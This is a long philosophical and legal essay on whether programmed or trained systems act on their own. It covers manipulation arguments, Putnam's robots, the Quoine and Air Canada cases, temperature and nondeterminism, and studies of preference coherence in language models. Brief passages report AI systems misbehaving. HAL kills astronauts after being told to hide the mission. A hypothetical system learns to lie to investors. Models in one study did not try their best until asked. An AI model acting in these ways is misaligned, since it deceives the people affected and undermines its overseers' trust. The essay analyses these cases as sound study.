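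The mechanism becomes his own when he takes responsibility for it, which people normally do as they grow up. A child learns that her choices have effects and that others can fairly praise or blame her for them, and she has to base these beliefs on evidence. In this way she makes ordinary deliberation her own, including deliberation about things she hasn't yet thought of.

On this view, when Plum is under remote control, the deliberation that produces the killing is clearly not his own, because he has taken responsibility for ordinary deliberation but not for deliberation that neuroscientists steer by radio. Ernie had a normal childhood and deliberates in the ordinary way, so the theft is his own action.

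Programming is harder to classify. Neuroscientists could implant in someone the belief that she is a fair target for blame, but this would not count as taking responsibility, because the belief would not rest on evidence. They could instead build a child who notices how her choices affect people and rightly concludes that she can fairly be blamed for them. She would have taken responsibility just as other children do, and it is hard to find anything wrong with how she did it except that somebody planned it.

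### Accepting that Plum did it

Michael McKenna thinks compatibilists should stop looking for differences between manipulation and ordinary determinism. In a 2008 paper he gave what he calls a hard-line reply, arguing that if Plum has everything a normal determined person has, we should be willing to accept that he is responsible even when someone has manipulated him. McKenna takes Pereboom's cases in reverse order, starting with ordinary determinism, where it is at least an open question whether Plum is responsible. If nothing relevant changes between the cases, it must still be an open question when neuroscientists manipulate him.

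At most two of these three claims can be true: the manipulated Plum is not responsible, the ordinary Plum is responsible, and there is no relevant difference between them. A consistent person's confidence in the three therefore can't add up to more than 200%. Someone who starts out 90% sure of each has a total of 270% and must give up at least 70 points. Logic alone doesn't determine which claim they should doubt. Pereboom would doubt that the ordinary Plum is responsible, McKenna that the manipulated Plum isn't, and a soft-liner that there is no relevant difference.

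Pereboom replied that someone who is undecided about determinism should be guided by the clearer case, which he takes to be manipulation. But we know far less about Plum, the manipulated man in his one-paragraph example, than about the ordinary people we have known all our lives. When a novel shows us a manipulated character's hesitations and reasons, we may blame him. McKenna's reply is uncomfortable because it lets people deliberately make a murderer and then punish him, though it also lets us punish the people who made him.

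### A plan and a blind cause

Some compatibilists accept that Ernie is not responsible but deny that ordinary determined people are like him. For example, *Manipulation and the Zygote Argument* rejects the second premise of Mele's argument. The obvious difference is that Diana intended Ernie to steal the painting, while no such intention lies behind an ordinary thief's actions.

Diana's plan does change how we explain the theft. If this arrangement of atoms would have produced an honest man, she would have chosen another. The theft therefore depends on what she wants, in the sense used in Kenton and colleagues' causal test for agents. But Ernie's decision also depends on his reasons. If he had learned that the painting was a fake, he would have left it on the wall, although Diana knew he would never learn any such thing.

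We can test whether Diana's intention matters in itself by removing it and keeping everything else the same. Suppose that in another universe lightning happens to assemble an identical zygote, which grows into a man with the same life as Ernie. He steals the same painting for the same reasons and regrets it in the same way. If Diana's intention alone made the theft not Ernie's, the lightning man could be guilty and Ernie innocent, even though examining the two men would reveal no difference between them.

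Ernie's action seems to be his own, because it came from his own reasons. Ownership of an action seems to be like the strength of a rope, which depends only on the rope, whoever made it and for whatever purpose. The view that Ernie's design makes the action someone else's isn't absurd, because history sometimes matters even when it leaves no trace. A perfect forgery of a banknote is still a forgery, since a banknote's value depends on who issued it.

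Diana can still be responsible for arranging the theft, just as a collector who hires a burglar is to blame without making the burglar any less guilty.

### Ziff's robots and Putnam's reply

Nearly half a century before Mele's book, philosophers were having much the same dispute about robots. In *The Feelings of Robots* (1959), Paul Ziff argues that robots can't literally have feelings because only living creatures can. He thought this followed from the meanings of the words, which made "the robot feels tired" a kind of contradiction.

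Ziff also appealed to programming. *Why Life is Necessary for Mind* (2010), which defends a similar view, quotes him as saying that what a robot does "will depend on the whim of the man who makes it". The maker could program it to act tired after lifting a feather. Ziff inferred that there are no psychological truths about robots, only about the people who make them. A year later, Samuel similarly attributed a program's intentions to its programmer.

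Lucas (1961) claimed in *Minds, Machines and Gödel* that a machine can't act on its own, because how it is made and what comes into it completely settle what it does. But in Mele's story, the same two things settle what Ernie does just as completely.

J. J. C. Smart objected to Ziff in the same year. Okamoto (2018) returns to their exchange in *"The Feeling of Robots" debate* and notes that Ziff's argument doesn't depend on any particular technology, so better robots alone would not refute it.

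Putnam (1964), in *Robots*, examines two arguments of this kind without attributing them to Ziff. According to one, a robot only "plays" behaviour as a gramophone record plays music, so if it tells a joke, we are really enjoying the programmer's wit. Putnam accepts this for a robot that is merely a library of routines, but asks us to imagine one that starts out as helpless as a baby, grows up among people and one day invents a joke. Its programmer invented a system that could eventually produce jokes, not the joke itself, and may have been no better than anyone else at predicting what the robot would say.

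According to the other argument, a robot has no real character of its own because someone could reprogram it at any time to behave in the opposite way. Putnam answers that surgeons might one day reprogram a criminal into a good citizen. They would not have turned him into a monster if he could still learn and change, perhaps even back into a criminal. Putnam adds that Oscar, his name for a robot with the same psychology as a human, can be "reprogrammed" only as far as a human can.

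That last claim is doubtful. Putnam counts two beings as having the same psychology if the same psychological laws describe both, whatever each is made of. But Oscar might obey all those laws and also have a socket in his neck, which no human has, through which a technician can rewrite his memory in ten seconds. An unused socket would not make Oscar's actions someone else's, just as Cosser's unused device did not make the shooting of Ridley an act of Cosser's. But if the technician used the socket every morning, that would matter a great deal to whether Oscar's actions were his own.

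Putnam's main objection is that both arguments rely only on the facts that somebody made the robots and that they are deterministic systems whose behaviour the maker selected in advance. Neither happens to be true of us. If we discovered that superintelligent creators had made us and foreseen our every remark, the arguments would imply that we are not conscious, and we would surely conclude that the arguments were wrong. Mele's Diana is such a creator, but Mele uses her to raise a doubt about responsibility. One can agree with Putnam that Ernie would be conscious and still wonder whether his theft was his own.

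Putnam concluded that whether Oscar is conscious calls for a decision, not a discovery. He said he would prefer to count robots like Oscar as conscious, because judging them by the hardness of their parts seemed to him as silly as judging people by skin colour. The abstract of the comments on his paper describes him as "too ready to give robots the vote".

### Needs, obedience and revision

*Why Life is Necessary for Mind* makes the best case for treating robots differently. A fly struggling to escape has needs that come from its own nature. If a welding robot keeps missing a joint because the metal is in the wrong place, it frustrates only the intentions of the people running the production line. This seems right about welding robots, which have nothing at stake in the weld.

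Design need not be what deprives the robot of aims of its own, since Diana designed Ernie, and he is alive and so has needs. But this doesn't show that only living things can have such aims. Putnam imagines two androids with the same program and the same designer, one made of something like protoplasm and the other of hardware. It would be strange if only the soft one could be conscious, and equally strange if only that one could have aims of its own.

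Disobedience would not prove that a robot had aims of its own. The philosopher Jay Rosenberg thought that a machine might show self-interest by acting against people, like HAL, the computer that kills astronauts in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. But in Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because its builders designed it to process information without concealing any, then required it to hide the mission's purpose from the crew. Conflicting instructions can produce behaviour that nobody ordered and that serves no aim of the machine's own.

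A better sign is whether a system can examine the aims it started with and change them. Cicero tells of the philosopher Stilpo, whose friends said that he was naturally fond of drink and women but had mastered these tendencies through study, so that nobody ever saw him drunk. Cicero grants that such faults may have natural causes, but says that getting rid of them depends on will, effort and training. A determinist will point out that the effort has causes too, but those causes include Stilpo's own judgement of his character. Chrysippus's stone can't examine its own shape or change it.

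A strict upbringing can damage this ability. If Plum's family had left him unable to see other people's suffering as a reason for anything, he would be less responsible for killing White. But a tumour that did the same damage would excuse him just as much, though nobody intended it. So the damage excuses him, and the family's intention affects only how far they share the blame.

A designer's intention is still useful evidence. If a shop builds a robot to advise customers and wants it to favour the shop's own brand of kettle, customers have good reason to suspect that it ignores the merits of other kettles, or that someone on the staff corrects it whenever it mentions one. They can test this by asking about a rival kettle that is plainly better. If the robot recommended that kettle, and kept doing so after the manager objected, it would be responding to the customers' reasons despite what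 its makers wanted.

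## The trading program in court

Customers can only guess whether someone intended a shop's robot to favour the shop's kettles, but a court can call the programmer as a witness. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), computer programs had made thirteen absurd trades around midnight, and nobody knew about them until morning. The Singapore Court of Appeal had to decide whose knowledge mattered.

Quoine ran an exchange in Singapore where people traded cryptocurrencies such as bitcoin and ether. It also did about 98% of the market-making there, constantly offering to buy and sell so that other users had someone to trade with. Its market-making program relied on prices from other exchanges. B2C2, an English company, traded on the exchange with software that one of its directors, Maxime Boonen, had designed almost entirely by himself.

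B2C2's program calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on the exchange. With too few orders, it could not have calculated a price and would have stopped. Boonen therefore gave it a fallback price for selling ether. He first chose a very high price, then 50 bitcoin for one ether, and finally 10.

On 13 April 2017 Quoine changed some passwords but forgot to update its market-making program, which could no longer fetch outside prices and stopped placing new orders. Offers on the exchange dwindled over the next six days. On 19 April the exchange's software calculated from the few left that two customers who had borrowed ether might be unable to repay it. The software bought ether for them at the best price available, which was soon B2C2's fallback price. B2C2 sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin. At the market rate of around 0.04 bitcoin for one ether, it would have received about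 12 bitcoin.

Quoine cancelled the trades the next day. B2C2 sued, because the exchange's terms said that a completed order was irreversible.

### Why the court needed somebody's state of mind

Quoine's main defence was unilateral mistake. A bad bargain is normally binding, but not if one side has made a fundamental mistake and the other side knows it. If a dealer means to quote a price per piece but writes "per pound", a buyer who notices the mistake can't hold him to that price.

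Singapore law has two versions of this defence. At common law, the contract is void if the other side actually knew about the mistake. In equity, a more flexible body of rules, the mistaken party can have the contract set aside if a reasonable person would have known about the mistake and the other side behaved unconscionably.

So Quoine needed to show that somebody on B2C2's side knew about the mistake or should have known. But nobody at B2C2 even knew that the trades were taking place. The court quoted two legal scholars, Low and Mik, who had pointed out that if this were enough to defeat the defence, it could never be used against anyone who traded by program, however obvious the other side's mistake.

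Four of the five judges decided that the relevant knowledge was the programmer's. They described B2C2's program as deterministic, meaning that it "will always produce precisely the same output given the same input". They added that it only followed its programming and could not work out its own responses when conditions changed. They therefore traced the program's output back to Boonen, who had set its limits.

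The majority asked whether Boonen knew, or should have known, that only someone making a mistake would ever accept the fallback price, and whether he was trying to take advantage of such a mistake. His knowledge was relevant from when he wrote the program until the programs made the contracts. If he had heard on 15 April that Quoine's prices had stopped, and had left his program running to profit, that would have counted against him.

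They concluded that he did not know and was not trying to. Boonen had mainly wanted to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something extraordinary happened. He thought a sale at that price was unlikely, and there was no sign that he had ever considered customers who traded with borrowed money. The majority accepted the trial judge's finding that his choice was opportunistic but not sinister. They also held that the customers had wrongly assumed the exchange would not break down, but had made no mistake about the terms, since the programs on both sides had worked as intended. Quoine therefore lost on the contract, though it won on the separate question of whether it had held the bitcoin on trust.

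### Lord Mance's dissent

The fifth judge, Jonathan Mance, relied on an email that B2C2 sent to Quoine at 6.15 the next morning, with the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". The majority gave it little weight because Boonen wrote it after the programs had made the contracts. Mance thought it showed that a person who looked at the trades saw at once that something had gone badly wrong. He would have asked what any reasonable trader who knew the circumstances of the trades would have thought. In his view the only possible answer was that there had been a major error, so he would have let Quoine cancel the trades in equity.

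Mance objected that the majority's test was almost impossible to meet. Boonen would have needed either to foresee the events of that particular night or to believe that every possible sale at his price must result from a mistake. Mance wrote that "computers are outworkers, not overlords", and he saw no reason to ignore the state of the market when people contract through computers, since a court considers it when they contract in person.

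The majority found it artificial to imagine what people would have thought about trades they had agreed to leave to programs. They also noted that the parties could have bargained for a right to review the trades but had not. This reasoning has some merit, because traders need to know when a sale is final. B2C2's software had resold nearly a third of the bitcoin on nine other exchanges before Quoine reversed the trades. Mance answered that equity can refuse to cancel a trade if cancelling it would harm an innocent third party.

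The judges disagreed about whether to consider what the programmer had known or what a hypothetical trader would have thought, but none of them suggested that the program itself knew anything.

### The same output, but nobody's answer

The majority's definition of "deterministic" combines two properties. The first is regularity, meaning that the program gives the same output whenever it receives the same input. The second is that the program can't develop its own responses, which concerns where those responses come from. B2C2's program had both properties, so the difference didn't affect the result, but other programs can have one without the other.

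Suppose B2C2 had trained a neural network on several years of trades. Training adjusts the network's weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input into an output. If B2C2 then fixed the weights, the network would always calculate the same price from the same list of orders. (Language models, however, can be set to vary their answers.) Imagine that the network calculates a price of 10 bitcoin when the list is empty. It would do so every time, but nobody chose that price, and perhaps nobody had ever considered an empty list. If a lawyer asked Boonen why the price was 10 bitcoin, he could only describe how he had trained the network.

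Suppose Boonen had instead written a rule that picked a fallback price at random between 9 and 11 bitcoin. The program would no longer always give the same output for the same input, so it would not be deterministic by the court's definition. But Boonen could still explain why the price was so high, and the court would have just as good a reason to examine what he knew.

The majority's argument therefore depends on somebody having chosen the response, not on the program's regularity. Arthur Samuel, who thought that nothing comes out of a machine that people did not put in, might have said that the network's price also came from people, since they had supplied the data and the training method. Even if he was right, a programmer who supplies a training method doesn't thereby know what price will result.

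The trial judge, Simon Thorley, had also linked the program's determinism to its lack of a mind. SCL's *What is the difference between a cryptocurrency trading platform and a kitchen blender?* (2019) quotes his remark that such programs "have no mind of their own" and his comparison with a blender. He said the relevant knowledge is the cook's when she uses the blender, but the programmer's when he writes trading software. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for artificial intelligence that could be said to have a mind of its own. But a trained network could cause the same difficulty without having a mind, because it might produce a price that its programmer knew nothing about.

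The majority's approach would partly work for trained programs, because the judges also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Suppose a manager notices that a trained program makes most of its money when a rival's data feed fails, and leaves it on for that reason. Her knowledge could count even though she didn't write the program. If nobody noticed, the contracts would probably stand under the majority's test. Under Mance's test, a court could still cancel them, because it would need to know only the price and the state of the market.

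The ruling doesn't settle which test applies to such a program. A lawyer could argue that a network with fixed weights is deterministic because it always gives the same output for the same input, and the opposing lawyer could reply that it developed its own responses during training.

### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias named the more general problem in his 2004 paper *The responsibility gap*. We usually hold a machine's manufacturer or operator responsible for what it does. Matthias argued that this is unfair if the machine learns, because its makers and users cannot in principle predict its behaviour and so lack the necessary control. He thought society would have to either give up such machines, which he considered unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility could not fill.

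But someone who can't predict exactly what will happen can still know there is a risk. A farmer who keeps a bull in a field with a footpath knows that it may charge someone, even if he doesn't know whom. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper for England and Wales, applies similar reasoning to an imaginary household robot that injures a baby while cleaning. The makers designed it to avoid harming people, it passed an enormous number of tests, and nobody can discover what went wrong. In the law of negligence, an injury can be reasonably foreseeable even if it was very unlikely and nobody could have foreseen exactly how it would happen. The makers therefore can't escape liability merely because the robot surprised them, though they may if they took all reasonable precautions. The family might then get nothing, which the Law Commission points out already happens with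 harm that doesn't involve AI.

Clyde & Co's *The UK Jurisdictional Taskforce Legal Statement and European developments* (2026) compares British and other European approaches with the revised EU Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product. Under the directive, an injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was at fault.

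The gap is harder to close when the law requires knowledge. The Law Commission imagines a company whose AI system writes to investors and learns that they are more likely to sign if it makes false statements. No human checks the messages. Someone commits the relevant English offence only if they make such a statement knowingly or recklessly. The company knows that the system is sending messages, but not that any particular message is false, and it may not have foreseen the risk. This resembles the Quoine case, except that no programmer chose what the system would say.

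The Law Commission also says that older systems, which follow human-written rules, are more predictable than systems that learn, and that they produce the same output for the same input. The first claim is reasonable, since an engineer can read a short list of rules more easily than millions of weights. But a trained network with fixed weights can also produce the same output for the same input.

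The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of English lawyers, is more optimistic. Its job is to clarify how English law applies to new technologies, according to Fountain Court Chambers' *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). In July 2026 it published a statement on AI. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the statement's conclusion that existing law can largely deal with harm caused by AI. The law firm Pinsent Masons adds that, according to the statement, the more a system can do without human input, the more likely its developer is to be liable for harm it causes when working by itself.

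Matthias thought a machine's independence weakened the case against its maker, but the taskforce thinks independence can strengthen that case. They can both be right, because Matthias was also concerned with moral responsibility, and a court can order a developer to pay for damage that was not its fault. The taskforce's statement doesn't bind the courts. Lavy, Munden and colleagues explain in *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* that the statement covers only non-deliberate harm under private law, so it doesn't settle whether the company that misled its investors committed a crime.

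### Who wrote the rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 distinguishes between programs in a way that would have helped the Singapore court. It defines an AI system as a machine-based system that has some autonomy and "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. An AI system may adapt after people start to use it, but doesn't have to.

The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on this definition exclude systems that only follow rules written solely by people. B2C2's program would probably not count as an AI system, while the trained network with fixed weights would, even though both always give the same output for the same input.

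The guidelines are less clear about programs that work things out from human-written rules. They count expert systems as AI systems, such as a program that diagnoses patients by reasoning from facts and rules supplied by doctors. But they exclude a chess program that looks ahead and scores positions by a fixed formula, without learning from data. The chess program also arrives at moves that nobody wrote down, and it is hard to see why combining doctors' rules is inference if searching through chess moves is not. Samuel's draughts program, which looked ahead in a similar way but learned its weights, would presumably count as an AI system.

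The definition determines which products the Act regulates, not who pays when one of them causes harm or whether any of them has goals of its own.

### The airline's chatbot

In a Canadian case about a chatbot, it made no difference who had written the rules. Jake Moffatt booked a flight with Air Canada in November 2022, after his grandmother died. Law360's *Court rejects Air Canada's remarkable denial of liability regarding misinformation* reports that the chatbot on the airline's website suggested he could apply for a bereavement fare afterwards. Air Canada's staff later told him he couldn't, and he claimed the $880 difference in fare.

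Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. In February 2024 British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal replied that the airline was in effect treating the chatbot as "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", which it called "a remarkable submission" (Sookman 2024, *Moffatt v. Air Canada*). The tribunal found that the chatbot was just part of Air Canada's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site, whether it came from a chatbot or a static page.

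Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, so the tribunal didn't need to find out what any programmer knew. According to the text of the decision on barnoldlaw (2024), a company in Air Canada's position must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate and not misleading. That duty would be the same whether the chatbot gave prewritten answers or composed its own.

Air Canada's liability also didn't depend on whether the chatbot was an agent in the philosophical sense. If a clerk at the ticket desk had given Moffatt the same advice, the airline would normally have been liable too, although a clerk has beliefs and can choose what to say. The tribunal decided who had to compensate Moffatt, and we can't infer from its decision that the chatbot chose nothing.

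*Legal dispositionism and artificially-intelligent attributions* warns that people can describe AI as autonomous to promote the legal conclusion they want. For example, describing a chatbot as responsible for its own actions draws attention away from the company that put it on the website. Comparing a program to a blender can be just as useful to someone who wants to shift attention from the machine to its programmer.

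The word "agent" adds to the confusion, because in law it usually means someone with authority to act for someone else. According to SCL's report on the trial, Quoine wanted the court to treat the trading programs as legal agents of the companies that used them, and Thorley refused. Agreeing would have changed how the court attributed knowledge and mistakes, but it would not have shown that the programs pursued goals or weighed options.

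Something can also have legal rights and duties of its own without being an agent in the philosophical sense. The Law Commission describes legal personality as a bundle of rights and obligations, and mentions that legal systems have granted forms of it to companies, temples in India and a river in New Zealand. It considers whether some AI systems should have it too. This might give injured people a party to sue, but developers might also use it to avoid liability, and the system would need its own money to pay damages. These considerations would apply even if the system made no choices. But some theorists want to grant legal personality only to systems with enough autonomy, awareness and intentionality. If Parliament adopted that test, courts would have to decide a question much closer to whether a program is an agent.

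## The language model: repeatable or variable at the turn of a setting

A user can often make a language model deterministic in the Singapore court's sense, or make its answers vary, by changing a single number. The model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it uses its weights and the text so far to calculate a score for every token in its vocabulary. The software then turns these scores into probabilities and uses them to draw the next token at random.

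The number is called the temperature, T. If token i has the score z_i, its probability is

p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

where exp(x) means e^x, and the sum in the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only three possible words, with scores of 2, 1 and 0.

| Temperature | First word | Second word | Third word | Chance that two runs pick the same word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
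| 2 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.51 |
| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 0.77 |
| Approaching 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

At exactly 0 the formula would divide by zero, so the software simply takes the word with the highest score.

The scores and the weights that produced them are the same in every row. Temperature takes effect only after the model has calculated the scores, and it never changes their order. If variation were a sign of agency, a user could turn a model into an agent by raising the temperature and undo this by lowering it. The software usually draws tokens with a seeded random-number generator, so someone who had the seed could repeat even a varied answer word for word.

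List draws a similar conclusion about free will. He thinks we should not expect an AI system's algorithms to be indeterministic, or ask whether the system is unpredictable.

Temperature can still affect what a model achieves. The model calculates its next scores from the text so far, including the tokens it has already produced, so one odd word can make the rest of an answer go wrong. At a very high temperature, all tokens are almost equally likely, so the model produces gibberish that serves no goal. This is a reason to doubt agency at high temperatures, where the model's output varies most.

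### Different answers at zero

Even at a temperature of 0, language models often give different answers to the same question. In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test in which the company sent a Qwen model the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times. It got 80 different answers, and the most common appeared 78 times. The answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

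The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. If it adds 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracts 10^20, it gets 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but if it subtracts 10^20 from 10^20 and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order in which it adds, so the scores depend slightly on how busy the server is. This rarely matters, but when two tokens have almost equal scores, it can change which one scores higher, and the answers then diverge.

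Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the arithmetic so that its order no longer depended on the number of requests, and all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the best version of this method took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how another group built on the method. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that the number and version of the processors can also change the answers. The problem is worst for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because a tiny early difference can change the steps that follow.

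Whether the model in the Feynman test behaved regularly depends on which circumstances we count as relevant. If all its users had repeated their requests, the server would have given the same answers. A single user sees only her own request, so to her the answers seem to vary for no reason. The variation depended on how many other people were using the server, which is no reason to think the model was free. It also didn't affect the truth of the answer, since Queens is part of New York City.

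### Choices that fit together

Researchers testing whether language models have goals usually look for a different kind of regularity. They ask whether a model's answers to many questions are consistent with one another, as they would be if the model had a settled view of what was better and worse. Such consistency counts in favour of agency, as it does under the intentional stance.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, gave 23 models pairs of outcomes from a list of 500 and made them say which they preferred. The outcomes included receiving a pet parrot and AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, in case a model favoured whichever option came first. They then looked for a single scale of value that would explain the choices. Each outcome x gets an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), which allows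 for some inconsistency, and the model should prefer x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which equals 0.5 at 0 and about 0.84 at 1. If the parrot has an average utility of 1 and the property right has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose the parrot about 84% of the time.

The larger the model, the better such a scale predicted its choices. Larger models also had fewer cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. A model that chose at random between each pair would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples, but the largest models did so in less than 1%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that these models have values in a meaningful sense.

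The absence of cycles doesn't show this by itself. A program that always picked the alphabetically first option would never produce a cycle, and it would value nothing. Some of the other results are harder to explain this way. The more capable models tended to value a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, at close to the average of its possible results. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time. The alphabetical program would do so only by chance.

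### Changing the question

In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that it is easy to fit a scale to a fixed set of choices, and that real values should also carry over to new cases. For example, a model that prefers a small public garden to a car park, and a large garden to a small one, should also prefer the large garden to the car park.

To test this, the researchers built 100 "ladders" of seven statements, each more desirable than the last in one particular respect. They compared every statement on a ladder with 30 others, 20 times each, at a temperature of 0. A coherent model should never choose the statements less often as they improve. On average, across 16 models and settings, only 59.5% of the sequences met this standard. The scores ranged from 10.1% for a model that had no training beyond predicting text to 80.1% for Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning switched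 on. The models picked the better statement 97.3% of the time when comparing two from the same ladder directly, but they often failed to apply that ranking when comparing each one with the 30 other statements.

Most sequences rose overall, but even a single small dip makes a sequence fail the test. A sequence that stays level still passes, and the averages for Opus 4.6 were notably flat, so some of its high score may come from responding very little to the improvements.

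These models ran at a temperature of 0, so random sampling can't explain their inconsistency. A model can give the same answer to each of two questions every time, even if the two answers conflict. Reasoning helped more than size did. The smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time without reasoning and 58.2% with it, while the full-sized version passed 41.3% of the time without it. If writing out reasons makes a model's choices more consistent with each other, the reasons probably have some influence on those choices, which is modest evidence for something like deliberation.

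In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of temperature. They had models compare 15 countries, for example on which had the more interesting culture, and counted how often a change to the set-up produced a statistically significant difference in the choices. For one Llama model, changing the temperature did so in 5% of the tests, about what chance alone would produce at the usual significance threshold. Rewording the question did so in 10%, and changing the task, for example from writing a news article to a Reddit post, did so in 37%.

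They also repeated part of the utility study with five models and 50 outcomes. The models ranked the outcomes in much the same order from task to task, with an average correlation of 0.96, but the rates at which they would trade one outcome for another varied more. For the typical pair, the highest rate was 2.47 times the lowest, so a model that valued one thing twice as much as another in a school essay might value it nearly five times as much in a video script.

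These shifts followed a pattern. All five models, for example, rated countries of the Global South more highly when writing a video script. A person might also defend one choice in a school essay and another on Reddit without changing her mind, because she is writing for different readers. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate a change in a model's preferences from a change in what it infers the user wants.

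It is more worrying if a preference depends on wording that has nothing to do with the choice, and here the evidence is mixed:

- *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) repeats a study of the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever kills one person to save several. After the question was reworded so that it no longer asked for advice or relied on a model's memory of the famous case, GPT-4o gave the utilitarian answer 99–100% of the time, as OpenAI's reasoning models did.
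- *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) reports that seven models changed their advice depending on whether the same odds appeared as a possible gain or a possible loss. The difference was larger than the difference between repeated answers to one wording.
- *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (2026) used 50 wordings and found stronger preferences when the question contained decisive or judgmental words than when it contained aesthetic ones.
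- *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) found no reliable change in four models across 262 reworded dilemmas, such as whether to move a dog or a watercolour out of the rain first.

In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raise the same doubt about surveys of models' cultural values, which may measure their own design rather than a property of the model.

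Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that people's choices also depend on wording. People choose differently when the same results are described as lives saved or as lives lost, but we don't conclude from this that they have no goals. So an unstable preference is weak evidence that a model isn't an agent. It is better evidence against crediting the model with that particular preference, since a real goal should survive unrelated changes.

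### A preference that doesn't motivate

A stable preference may still have no effect on what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first measured the preferences of seven models in much the same way as the 2025 study. The resulting scales predicted 94.4% of the choices that had been held back for testing. The researchers then entered the models in imaginary competitions to write essays, grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations. If a piece won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model had ranked either high or low.

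A panel of other language models compared the pieces without knowing what the sponsor had promised. Pieces written for a preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Pieces written after a direct appeal to try hard won 76.8% of the time, so the models writing them could do better work. What the sponsor would fund did affect their writing when the cause was plainly harmful, and those pieces won only 40.5% of comparisons with pieces written for no cause.

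This counts against treating the measured preferences as goals, because a goal should make some difference to what one does to achieve it. It isn't conclusive, since a conscientious translator would do equally good work whether her fee went to a cats' home or a dogs' home, even if she much preferred cats. But the models improved when someone asked them to, so they were not already doing their best.

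### Systematic and incoherent errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply the idea of consistency to mistakes. If a model pursues the wrong goal, it should tend to go wrong in the same way each time. If it has no stable goal, its mistakes should be scattered. They separate the two with a standard formula:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer to a question is 10. One model always answers 13, while another answers 7 half the time and 13 the other half. Every answer is off by 3, so both models have an average squared error of 9. The first model's average answer is 13, so its bias is 3 and its variance is 0. The second model's average answer is 10, so its bias is 0 and its variance is 9. The researchers call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence", which is 0 for the first model and 1 for the second. For multiple-choice questions,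 they used a version of the formula that works with probabilities.

The researchers usually collected at least 30 answers to each question, from models including Claude Sonnet 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini. The tests covered science, general knowledge, programming and safety. The longer the models reasoned, the more incoherent their errors were. When the researchers divided a model's answers to the same science question into longer and shorter attempts, the longer ones were about as accurate but their errors were more incoherent, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. In the Qwen3 family, larger models made more coherent errors than smaller ones on easy questions. On the hardest questions, their errors were at least as incoherent as those of smaller models, though that trend was noisy.

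The study that found reasoning makes preferences more coherent compared models with and without reasoning across related questions. This one compared long and short attempts at a single question, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict. Hägele and colleagues also found that allowing more reasoning made most models' errors slightly more coherent.

They expect that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, the failures will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal. Their results give this some support, but a systematic error need not come from a goal. A model that always gives the wrong year for a battle has a large bias, but it may simply have a false belief. The measure of coherence also depends on the model's settings. If an engineer set the temperature to 0 and kept the prompt and the arithmetic fixed, the model would give only one answer to each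 question. Its variance would then be 0 and every mistake would count as perfectly coherent, although its weights would not have changed.

### Free will in Minecraft

The Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela argued in 2025 that some systems built on language models already have free will, in a functional sense. His abstract, reprinted in Ethical Psychology's *Artificial intelligence and free will* (2025), is about agents that combine a language model with memory, planning and a way to act. Such an agent sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and adjusts its tactics in response to what happens. Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* describes his two examples, an agent called Voyager that plays the computer game Minecraft and an imaginary killer drone with the abilities of today's unmanned aircraft. He thinks both meet List's three conditions,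 because we have to assume they do to understand and predict them.

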